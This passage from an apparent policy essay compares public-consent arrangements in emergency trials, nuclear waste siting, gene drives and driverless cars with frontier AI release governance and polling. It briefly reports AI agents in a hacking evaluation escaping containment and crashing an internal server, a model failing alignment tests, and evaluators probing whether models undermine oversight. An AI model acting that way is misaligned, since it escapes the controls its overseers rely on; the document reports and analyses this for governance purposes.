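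### Patients who cannot answer

American rules for emergency research, unlike the launch rules, require consultation with the public. A patient with severe bleeding or a stopped heart may be unconscious, and the treatment under study may have to start within minutes, before anyone can find a relative. Since 1996, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed such research without consent under strict conditions.

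The patient's life must be in danger, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and researchers must have no practicable way to do it with only patients who consent. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people at a hospital or university, checks these conditions. The board also needs the concurrence of a doctor who is not taking part in the study, which is quite similar to the military arrangement.

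Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. They must publish the plans and expected risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and an independent committee must monitor the data during the trial. A family member who can be reached before treatment can object. Many trials also let people opt out in advance, for example by wearing a bracelet.

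The regulation also requires a board that rejects a trial to give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them on to the FDA and to other boards considering the same trial or a similar one. A sponsor therefore cannot take a rejected study to a more lenient hospital without disclosing the rejection.

### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known test of these rules was a trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin. Between 2003 and 2006, ambulance crews gave either PolyHeme or salt water to about 700 injured patients in shock. Ambulances do not usually carry blood, so there was a good case for testing a substitute on the way to hospital.

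However, patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to 12 hours, even after reaching a hospital that had blood. In 2006 the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued in an open letter that this part of the trial broke the rules, because donated blood is a proven treatment. The boards had approved it, and the consultations had not stopped it.

The consulted communities also did not know about the heart attacks in an earlier trial on surgical patients. Of the 81 people who received PolyHeme in that trial, 10 had heart attacks, compared with none of the 71 in the comparison group. The Wall Street Journal brought this to wide attention in 2006, about two years into the new trial. Northfield disputed that PolyHeme had caused the heart attacks.

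In the ambulance trial, 13.4% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance, but heart attacks were also more common with PolyHeme. The FDA declined to approve the product in 2009. Research normally finds that some promising treatments do not work, and this does not make a trial unethical. The consultation failed because people gave their views without knowing about the earlier heart attacks.

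Surveys suggest that most people accept emergency research without patient consent. In 2019, William Feldman and colleagues reviewed consultation surveys for 27 trials, covering more than 40,000 people. Approval ranged from just under 60% to just under 90%, depending on the question. People were more willing to have a trial in their community than to endorse the principle of enrolling patients without consent.

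At 70% approval, a trial with 700 patients would include about 210 people who would have refused, if the patients held the same views as the people surveyed. Feldman and colleagues found that Black people and men made up a larger share of the patients than of those consulted, so the patients' views may have differed. The regulation also sets no minimum level of approval, so a review board can let a trial go ahead even if the community consulted opposes it.

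### Towns that can refuse nuclear waste

Some countries give the exposed community a veto over where to bury used nuclear fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act, the government cannot approve a repository unless the host municipality agrees. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, voted 20 to 7 in favour. Parliament then ratified the government's decision by 159 votes to 3, and the waste company has since built the repository there.

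Voters in two northern Swedish municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected a nuclear waste repository in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and Sweden's waste company left. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants and chose a site in Östhammar in 2009. Östhammar's council approved the project in 2020, and the government approved it in 2022. Swedish law lets the government override a municipal veto in some circumstances, but the government never needed to use that power.

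Money could have bought the vote, so the Swedish arrangement is worth copying. Östhammar and its rival, Oskarshamn, agreed with the industry on a development fund of up to 2 billion kronor. Three quarters would go to the municipality that did not get the repository, because the chosen town would already have the jobs.

In 2010, Canada began asking communities to volunteer to host its used nuclear fuel, and 22 expressed interest. In November 2024, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization selected a site in northwestern Ontario after the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both declared themselves willing. The First Nation stressed that it had agreed to further study of the site and had not approved the project. It was still unclear who else should have had a say. Ignace is about 40 kilometres from the site, and another nearby community, Eagle Lake First Nation, went to court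 because the organisation had not treated it as a host. Trucks or trains will also carry the fuel past many towns that had no vote on the project.

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state object to a repository but allowed Congress to overrule the objection. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's governor vetoed the project in April 2002, and by July both houses of Congress had voted to override him. The state kept fighting the project in the courts and in Congress, and the Obama administration dropped it in 2010. The country still has no permanent repository for the spent fuel from its nuclear power stations.

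A real veto can get things built faster than a fake one. Storuman and Malå could say no without a decade of litigation, and the Swedish company could look elsewhere. But the veto was not the only difference, because Eurajoki and Östhammar knew the nuclear industry and depended on it for jobs, while Nevada had no nuclear power stations. A government can also accept a local veto much more easily when it has several possible sites, since Finland would still have had the waste if every town had refused.

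### Mosquitoes that leave the village

Gene drive is a genetic technique that makes an altered gene pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use it to reduce or alter the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year. Nobody living near a release could opt out, because mosquitoes bite everyone. A successful drive could also spread across borders.

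Target Malaria, an international research consortium, therefore sought what it called community acceptance. In Burkina Faso its staff spent years explaining the work in villages near its laboratory, and villagers agreed to it through their own representatives. The project asked for individual consent only when its work involved someone directly, such as collecting mosquitoes in a family's house. It also moved in stages. In 2019 it released genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. These mosquitoes had no gene drive, and the release was a first step meant to build experience and trust.

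On 11 August 2025 the project released a second strain, again without a gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan. The national biosafety authorities had permitted the release, and the village had agreed to it. Within days the authorities suspended the work, and on 22 August the government ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. The decision followed a campaign by opponents. Some raised concerns about ecological risks and foreign control of the research, and others spread false claims.

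The village's agreement had little effect without the government's approval, and a military government that had taken power in 2022 could suddenly withdraw that approval. Supporters can fairly complain that the state overruled the people who had spent years learning about the project. Opponents also had a reasonable objection, because a later gene drive would reach many villages that had not agreed to it. The people most likely to die of malaria, mainly small children, were not separately represented on either side.

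Stopping was possible because the released males carried no gene drive, so their altered genes would fade from the population. A decision to stop after the release of a working drive might have come too late.

### Pedestrians and driverless cars

Regulators allow driverless cars on public roads without asking pedestrians. In California, companies need a permit from the state's motor vehicle department to operate the cars and another from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers. In 2023, San Francisco officials objected that driverless taxis were getting in the way of fire engines and ambulances. The city had no power to veto an expansion of the service, and the commission approved one that August by a vote of 3 to 1.

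According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the fire department had reported 55 such incidents, a total that later rose to 74. None had definitely harmed anyone. Eleven of the 74 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district that is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls. The call volume probably explains part of the cluster, but companies kept testing there.

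That October, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, lost track of where she was, then dragged her as it pulled over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented what happened. A permit system can therefore react quickly after an injury, though this one did less to protect the pedestrian beforehand.

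Companies usually defend driverless cars by comparing their total harm with that of human drivers. Koopman and Widen object that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk. They imagine a system that halves all road deaths but doubles the deaths of pedestrians. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the change would look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians killed | 20 | 40 |
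| Other people killed | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Fifty fewer people would die, but the people in the cars would benefit while pedestrians would be harmed. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve. Koopman and Widen would instead require a vehicle to satisfy several constraints, which could include limits on the risk to particular groups and a ban on breaking traffic laws, even where breaking them might reduce crashes.

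The example is hypothetical, and the evidence so far suggests the opposite for at least one company. Waymo's analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles, published in 2025, found far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to cause. Waymo could show this only because it counted those crashes separately, as Koopman and Widen recommend.

Meeting such limits doesn't mean the public has agreed to the risk. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) compare car safety standards with MIL-STD-882E and point out that a system can meet a risk criterion without the public accepting it, because people respond to more than the calculated risk. Their example is an air defence system near a city, which drops debris on the people it protects even when it works perfectly. Residents might well accept the same debris in wartime that they would refuse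 in peacetime.

### What AI could borrow

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It lacks most of the features that make these arrangements workable:

| Activity | Where harm could fall | Who could answer for the exposed | How well anyone can estimate the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch | Mostly near the flight path | Local and foreign governments, though they have no veto | Roughly, from physics and past flights |
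| Emergency trial | Patients of the hospitals taking part | Community representatives and review boards | Roughly, from earlier trials |
| Waste repository | Near the site and the transport routes | A council or First Nation | Fairly well for decades, less well for millennia |
| Gene drive | Wherever the mosquitoes spread | Villages and national governments | Poorly, before any release |
| Driverless cars | Streets where they operate | A city government | Well, after enough miles |
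| Frontier model | Almost anywhere | Nobody yet | Poorly for the worst outcomes |

The Range Commanders Council warns that the plausible values for a rocket launch's computed risk can span several orders of magnitude, even though engineers can map the debris. It tells launch ranges to examine that uncertainty whenever the estimate exceeds a third of the collective risk limit. An AI developer has no comparable map, so an estimate just below a limit would give very little assurance that the actual risk is below it.

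Local vetoes are even harder to transfer to AI. Eurajoki could refuse a repository because everyone knew where it would go. A town could refuse to host a model's data centre, but the model would still reach residents over the internet.

The pace of AI releases is another obstacle. The Canadian search took 14 years and Target Malaria spent years in a handful of villages, while AI companies release new models every few months. A community could at best agree to conditions that cover a series of models, as with a developer's test runs.

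Other parts transfer more easily because they do not depend on geography. If one reviewer rejected a model, its developer could be required to disclose that refusal to every later reviewer, as the sponsor of an emergency trial does. The developer could also be required to publish the risks before a test and the results afterwards, including unfavourable results from earlier models. The communities consulted about PolyHeme did not have the earlier unfavourable results. Finally, the developer could be required to report the expected effect on bystanders separately from the benefit to users, so that better medical advice for subscribers does not cancel out a greater risk of cyberattack for everyone else.

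Some uses of AI affect a known community in a known place. A hospital that wants to try an AI system on emergency patients can consult the people who live nearby, and a city can count the pedestrians whom driverless taxis injure. The existing methods could work there with modest changes. They are least useful for the general-purpose model on which such systems are built, because its developer may not know that the hospital or the taxi company is using it.

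## Choosing an institution to concur on the public's behalf

In most cases, employees of the company that built a frontier model decide whether it is safe enough to release. A public representative would have to fit into the company's procedures or replace them.

### Who accepts the risk now

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, internal specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop and deploy. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

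One exception resembles user concurrence. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to a danger competitors are creating anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. But Anthropic judges whether the risk is high and how much the argument matters, so it controls when the extra approval is required, much as whoever controls a military risk matrix controls when user concurrence is required.

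The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still says it would strongly consider a pause, and that it would delay a highly capable model if the company clearly led the field. The reasoning may be sound, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

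Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate approves or rejects the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit.

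OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, comes closer to the military vocabulary because it has a section on accepting the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI documents why that risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions the justification might fail, which is a sensible way to limit an acceptance. But the section names no official who accepts the risk, and OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts but doesn't have to. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, so it would have done little about the July test.

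These arrangements are changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way. Accounts also differ on who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

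The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* left the decision to internal councils. When a model reached an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council would approve the response plan. The company aimed to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks but did not need their agreement.

A developer's internal procedures can stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Shelving a flagship product is expensive, so this is good evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. If it had decided to release the model anyway, the people exposed to the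 risk would have had no representative to object.

### Boards, trusts and safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest candidate inside a company. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. In safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can halt a release.

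The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that there had been no pushback.

The committee formally represents more people than any government does, because its duty is to humanity, but none of those people chose its members or can remove them. In September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that OpenAI's website lists as customers. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

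It is also unclear how much the committee knows. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed the evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. If nobody had, the committee's power to stop a release did not protect the public from the test.

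Anthropic's Trust is more independent but has less power. The trustees own no shares, and since April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But they usually hear about a decision after the chief executive has made it. If every report that found a high risk needed their approval in advance, the Trust would be a fairly serious internal check, though the people exposed to the risk would still not have given it any authority.

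### Business customers

Business customers are the nearest match to "users" in the military standard. A hospital or bank can test a model, negotiate the contract or refuse to buy. Large customers can also set conditions. For example, OpenAI has proposed that US federal agencies refuse to use frontier models that lack a recognised safety evaluation.

A customer that refuses a model prevents only its own use of it. A bank that turns down a model because criminals could misuse it is still exposed to those criminals, who can subscribe to it themselves. Customers also have a conflict of interest, because they want the model's capabilities, just as an Air Force command wants its new aircraft, while much of the risk falls on other people. A company director whose business depends on the model has the same conflict. Customers could reasonably concur on risks to their own data and operations, but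 they should not concur for third parties.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving outsiders much better access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would work with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely, but it did not block or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

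Access to private evidence allowed METR, an outside body, to disagree publicly with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. However, the review appeared 16 weeks after that date, and Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to carry on.

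The public also has to take much of METR's work on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a decent reason because a careless disclosure could increase the risk. A public representative with legal access to the evidence could check METR's conclusions without making the evidence public.

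OpenAI followed in November with a more limited pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of the assessors have described their terms:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work.
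- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but he also welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

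None of these assessors can block a model, and simply giving them a veto would be a mistake. The developer chooses the assessor and negotiates the terms, so it could replace one that refused too often. The assessors also have no claim to speak for the public, however good their science. They would be more useful as technical staff to a representative of the public, reporting to both the representative and the company.

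### What the US government has already done

The US government has already stopped releases under a policy it describes as voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the events. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

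By August, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The government clearly meets the fifth condition, because it can say no and a leading company will comply. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which suggests that a refusal need not end a product. But the government's criteria are secret, so it is impossible to tell whom it was protecting. Export controls are designed mainly to limit what foreigners can obtain, rather than to protect people from accidents or misused products. The secrecy also prevents developers from knowing how to earn approval and the public from knowing whether an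 approved model met any particular safety standard.

### Three proposals for a federal role

Three proposals published in 2026 disagree about whether an official should be able to refuse.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

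This would give CAISI less power than a user representative has. CAISI might stay silent only because it lacked staff or computers, unlike a commander in an Air Force interim acceptance, and the release could be permanent. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them.

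OpenAI also wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with leaving each release to the developer. OpenAI argues that a new agency needs time to build expertise, and that disclosure, audits and liability would hold developers to account in the meantime. That is a good argument for introducing a veto gradually, but it doesn't justify leaving one out of the finished system.

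Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, does include a veto. As Khan describes it, the government would test models somewhat like the way the FAA tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

ARI would have the government examine developers continuously and give senior officials an emergency power to halt development, internal use or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they put the burden of proof on the government. Under concurrence, the developer has to wait until someone agrees. The blueprint comes closer to concurrence where it says that work should stop during a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate, until the dispute is resolved.

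OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those laws years before the federal methods were ready, leaving neither system working in the meantime. ARI would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

### States, legislatures and foreign regulators

State attorneys general can sometimes act before anyone is harmed. OpenAI needed permission from California and Delaware to restructure, and their attorneys general used that leverage to preserve the safety committee's power. Such opportunities are rare, though. California, for example, sued over the July break-in four months after it happened.

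State legislatures have done more to make companies disclose their practices. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. But ARI notes that these laws do not ensure that a framework is adequate. Developers also do not need a state's agreement before releasing a model.

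A legislature is also too slow to review models one by one. Khan gives the example of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. Congress is better placed to create a representative, define its powers and dismiss or replace its members if they do badly.

The European Union has more formal authority than any US state. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, which helps with compliance but keeps the oversight inside OpenAI's corporate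 group.

Britain's AI Security Institute has excellent technical access and little legal power. It reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its safeguards off, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tests unreleased models by agreement with developers, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

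No international body has authority over releases. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its role is to assess evidence. OpenAI suggests that national AI safety institutes could develop shared tests and help governments check whether developers have put agreed safeguards in place. Foreign governments would then be better informed but would still have no say over releases.

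The candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Speaks for the exposed? | Equal rank? | Outside the developer's chain of command? | Informed before exposure? | Can block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | By its mission, but the exposed did not choose it | Yes | Barely, since the boards overlap | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic's Trust | As above | Yes | Mostly | Usually not | Only in one situation |
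| Business customers | Only for themselves | Depends on their size | Yes | Rarely | Only their own use |
| Embedded assessors | No | No | Mostly, but the company picks them | Sometimes | No |
| US government | For Americans | Yes | Yes, unless it is a customer | Up to 30 days before release, if the company cooperates | Yes, on secret criteria |
| UK institute | For people in Britain | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
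| European Commission | For people in the EU | Yes | Yes | Partly | In the EU, but not in advance |
| State attorneys general | For their state | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Through a court, or when a company needs a favour |
| Legislatures | For their voters | Yes | Yes | Rarely | By passing a law |
| International body | In principle, for everyone | Does not exist | Does not exist | Does not exist | Does not exist |

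The bodies that know most about the models can't refuse, and most of those that can refuse learn about a model late or represent only some of the people exposed. The US government comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but it has two conflicts of interest.

### A government that wants the model

The US government buys frontier AI and wants American companies to lead the field. Anthropic's model, Claude, was reportedly used in the American raid on Venezuela and in choosing targets in Iran, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Under the June order, parts of the government can get a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An official who reviews the model's dangers during that time may have colleagues who are eager to use it.

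Because of this conflict, the government might approve a risky model because the military needs it, or withhold approval to pressure a company in a contract dispute. Anthropic and the Pentagon have already clashed over the use of AI in autonomous weapons and surveillance. When the approval criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a bargaining tactic.

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to a separate commission. The FAA's space office still has both jobs, since federal law requires it to encourage commercial launches and to protect the public from them. CAISI has a milder version of this conflict. When the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, the department also assigned it to resist burdensome foreign regulation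 of American technology.

A separate agency with no role in buying or promoting AI would remove much of the conflict of interest for ordinary releases. It would be less effective when the danger comes from the government's own use of the model. Even a perfectly reliable model would be dangerous if someone used it to stage a coup. Forethought notes that existing checks on military and intelligence activity are weak, and that companies would struggle to police it because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Human officials can refuse unlawful orders, as South Korean commanders did in 2024, but a government that replaces them with obedient AI loses that safeguard.

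When the military or the intelligence agencies want to deploy a model in a new and dangerous role, the public's representative should be outside the executive branch. A congressional committee with security clearance could concur before deployment. It would need far better access and more technical staff than legislatures usually have. A committee controlled by the president's party might also approve everything, so it would be sensible to require agreement from members of both parties.

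### One government deciding for everyone

Suppose a model's release would add ten days to the average American's life expectancy and one day to everyone else's, while the risk of a catastrophe would take three days from each person. Americans would gain seven days each and everyone else would lose two. With 330 million Americans in a world of 8 billion people, the net loss would be about 13 billion days of life. An honest American agency that counted only Americans would still approve the release.

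Congress could instead instruct the agency to count foreign deaths the same as American deaths, which would be an easy and useful improvement. But an agency that answers only to American voters may not follow that instruction very closely when protecting foreign lives threatens American jobs.

If every country had to agree to a release, as each military service must on a shared program, any one of them could cause a stalemate, or block a model to win an unrelated concession. A small panel with members chosen by different regions of the world, and with the power to refuse only the most dangerous releases, would be more workable. A refusal might need two or three votes, so that one country could not block a release alone. The United States and China would have to accept the panel, and neither has an obvious reason to do so yet.

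Until then, other governments could at least have a right to see the risk assessment and object before the decision. That right would be weak, as Britain found with Starship. Governments with large markets have more leverage, because a company that wants to sell in Europe, for example, may find it easier to apply European safeguards everywhere. They don't have that leverage over a model that the company uses only internally, and countries whose markets are too small to matter to the company don't have it at all.

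### Should the representative be a government?

A democratic government has a claim to concur on the public's behalf that is comparable to a commander's authority over pilots. It already decides which medicines and aircraft are safe enough for people who never examined them, and voters can remove it. Company committees and evaluators lack this authority.

A government, unlike a company, can also apply the same rule to every developer in its territory, so none of them falls behind the others by complying. Anthropic justified its weaker policy by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals, and the head of Google DeepMind has expressed a similar concern. Foreign developers would remain a problem, but a smaller one than if each company acted alone. A public agency can also compel companies to provide evidence, and it has access to classified expertise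 on weapons that private evaluators lack.

One argument against having a government agency concur on the public's behalf is that it may lack the competence. Khan notes that there are still no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods for measuring self-improvement together with the companies it is evaluating. An agency that depends on a company's engineers to understand a model may gradually adopt their view of it. The agency may also refuse to concur too often, because officials may get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a cure they delayed.

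A more serious concern is that an agency with the power to decide which companies may run the most capable AI could favour the government's friends or reserve the best models for the state. The secrecy of the current American framework makes this danger quite realistic. Someone who distrusts the government in office could reasonably prefer several weaker checks, such as company boards, outside assessors, courts and foreign regulators, to a single strong one.

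But several weak checks can all fail at once. In July, OpenAI had a safety committee, state law applied to it, and the federal government had a voluntary framework, yet none of these prevented the break-in. A stronger check is worth having if its powers are narrow and the public can see how it uses them.

The best candidate is therefore an independent commission that Congress creates by statute. Its members would serve fixed terms, have no financial interest in AI companies and take no part in buying or promoting AI. They would need to be senior enough to refuse a chief executive with direct access to the president. The assessors already working inside the companies could report to the commission, which would publish its criteria and its reasons, with redactions where necessary. Courts could review a refusal, and a congressional committee would take the commission's place for dangerous uses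 by the state. Who should set the level of risk the commission may accept is a separate question.

The commission would be legitimate in the ordinary sense that an elected legislature created it. But most of its members would be healthy professionals, so they would need a way, such as a citizens' assembly, to find out what people in other circumstances would accept.

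## Asking the public directly through polls, assemblies and votes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, proposed something quite similar to user concurrence for the most powerful AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. Five Nobel laureates signed it, and the number of signatures has since passed 71,000.

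The two conditions split the decision much as MIL-STD-882E does, with scientists in place of the risk acceptance authority and the public in place of the user representative. The prohibition stays in force until both actively agree to lift it.

The statement gives no way to measure buy-in. A law based on it would have to specify which country's public to ask, what to ask them, what share must agree, and who declares that this share has been reached. The scientific condition has a similar gap, because scientific consensus has no equivalent of the named official who signs a military risk acceptance.

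### The poll that came with the statement

The institute released a poll at the same time that comes closest to defining buy-in. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It counts people as "bought in" if they think companies should develop the technology through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. People are "not bought in" if they would never allow it, or would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. For superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, 16% were bought in, 64% were not, and 16% were ambiguous.

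The 64% combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would wait for the confirmation, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. If scientists reached a consensus on safety, the 34% might agree but the 30% presumably would not, so buy-in could rise to about 70% at most, unless some people changed their minds. A law that defined "strong" as three quarters of the public would therefore come close to a permanent ban. A simple majority would be within reach, because the 34% and the 16% already bought in add up to half.

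Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible", while 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. But respondents could support several approaches, and the three most popular were heavy regulation, regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that for software. Drugs need approval before sale and most software does not, so many people must have supported two incompatible systems. They clearly wanted some oversight, but their answers don't show whether a particular release should need permission.

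### Slower, stopped or approved first

Polls by organisations not involved in the statement also find that most Americans want more caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits at random. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought the pace was too fast in February.

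Poll questions about stopping AI are more relevant to concurrence than questions about its pace, because a person can dislike the pace and still want the next model. But these questions sometimes combine slowing with stopping, and only stopping amounts to a refusal. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September, nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

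There is also strong support for checks before release. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, in which 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release. Given a choice, 68% preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, and 20% preferred a lighter touch. Of all these questions, this one probably comes closest to measuring support for government approval, since a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator agrees.

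### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute also showed how much depends on what else is on offer. It asked the same voters to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
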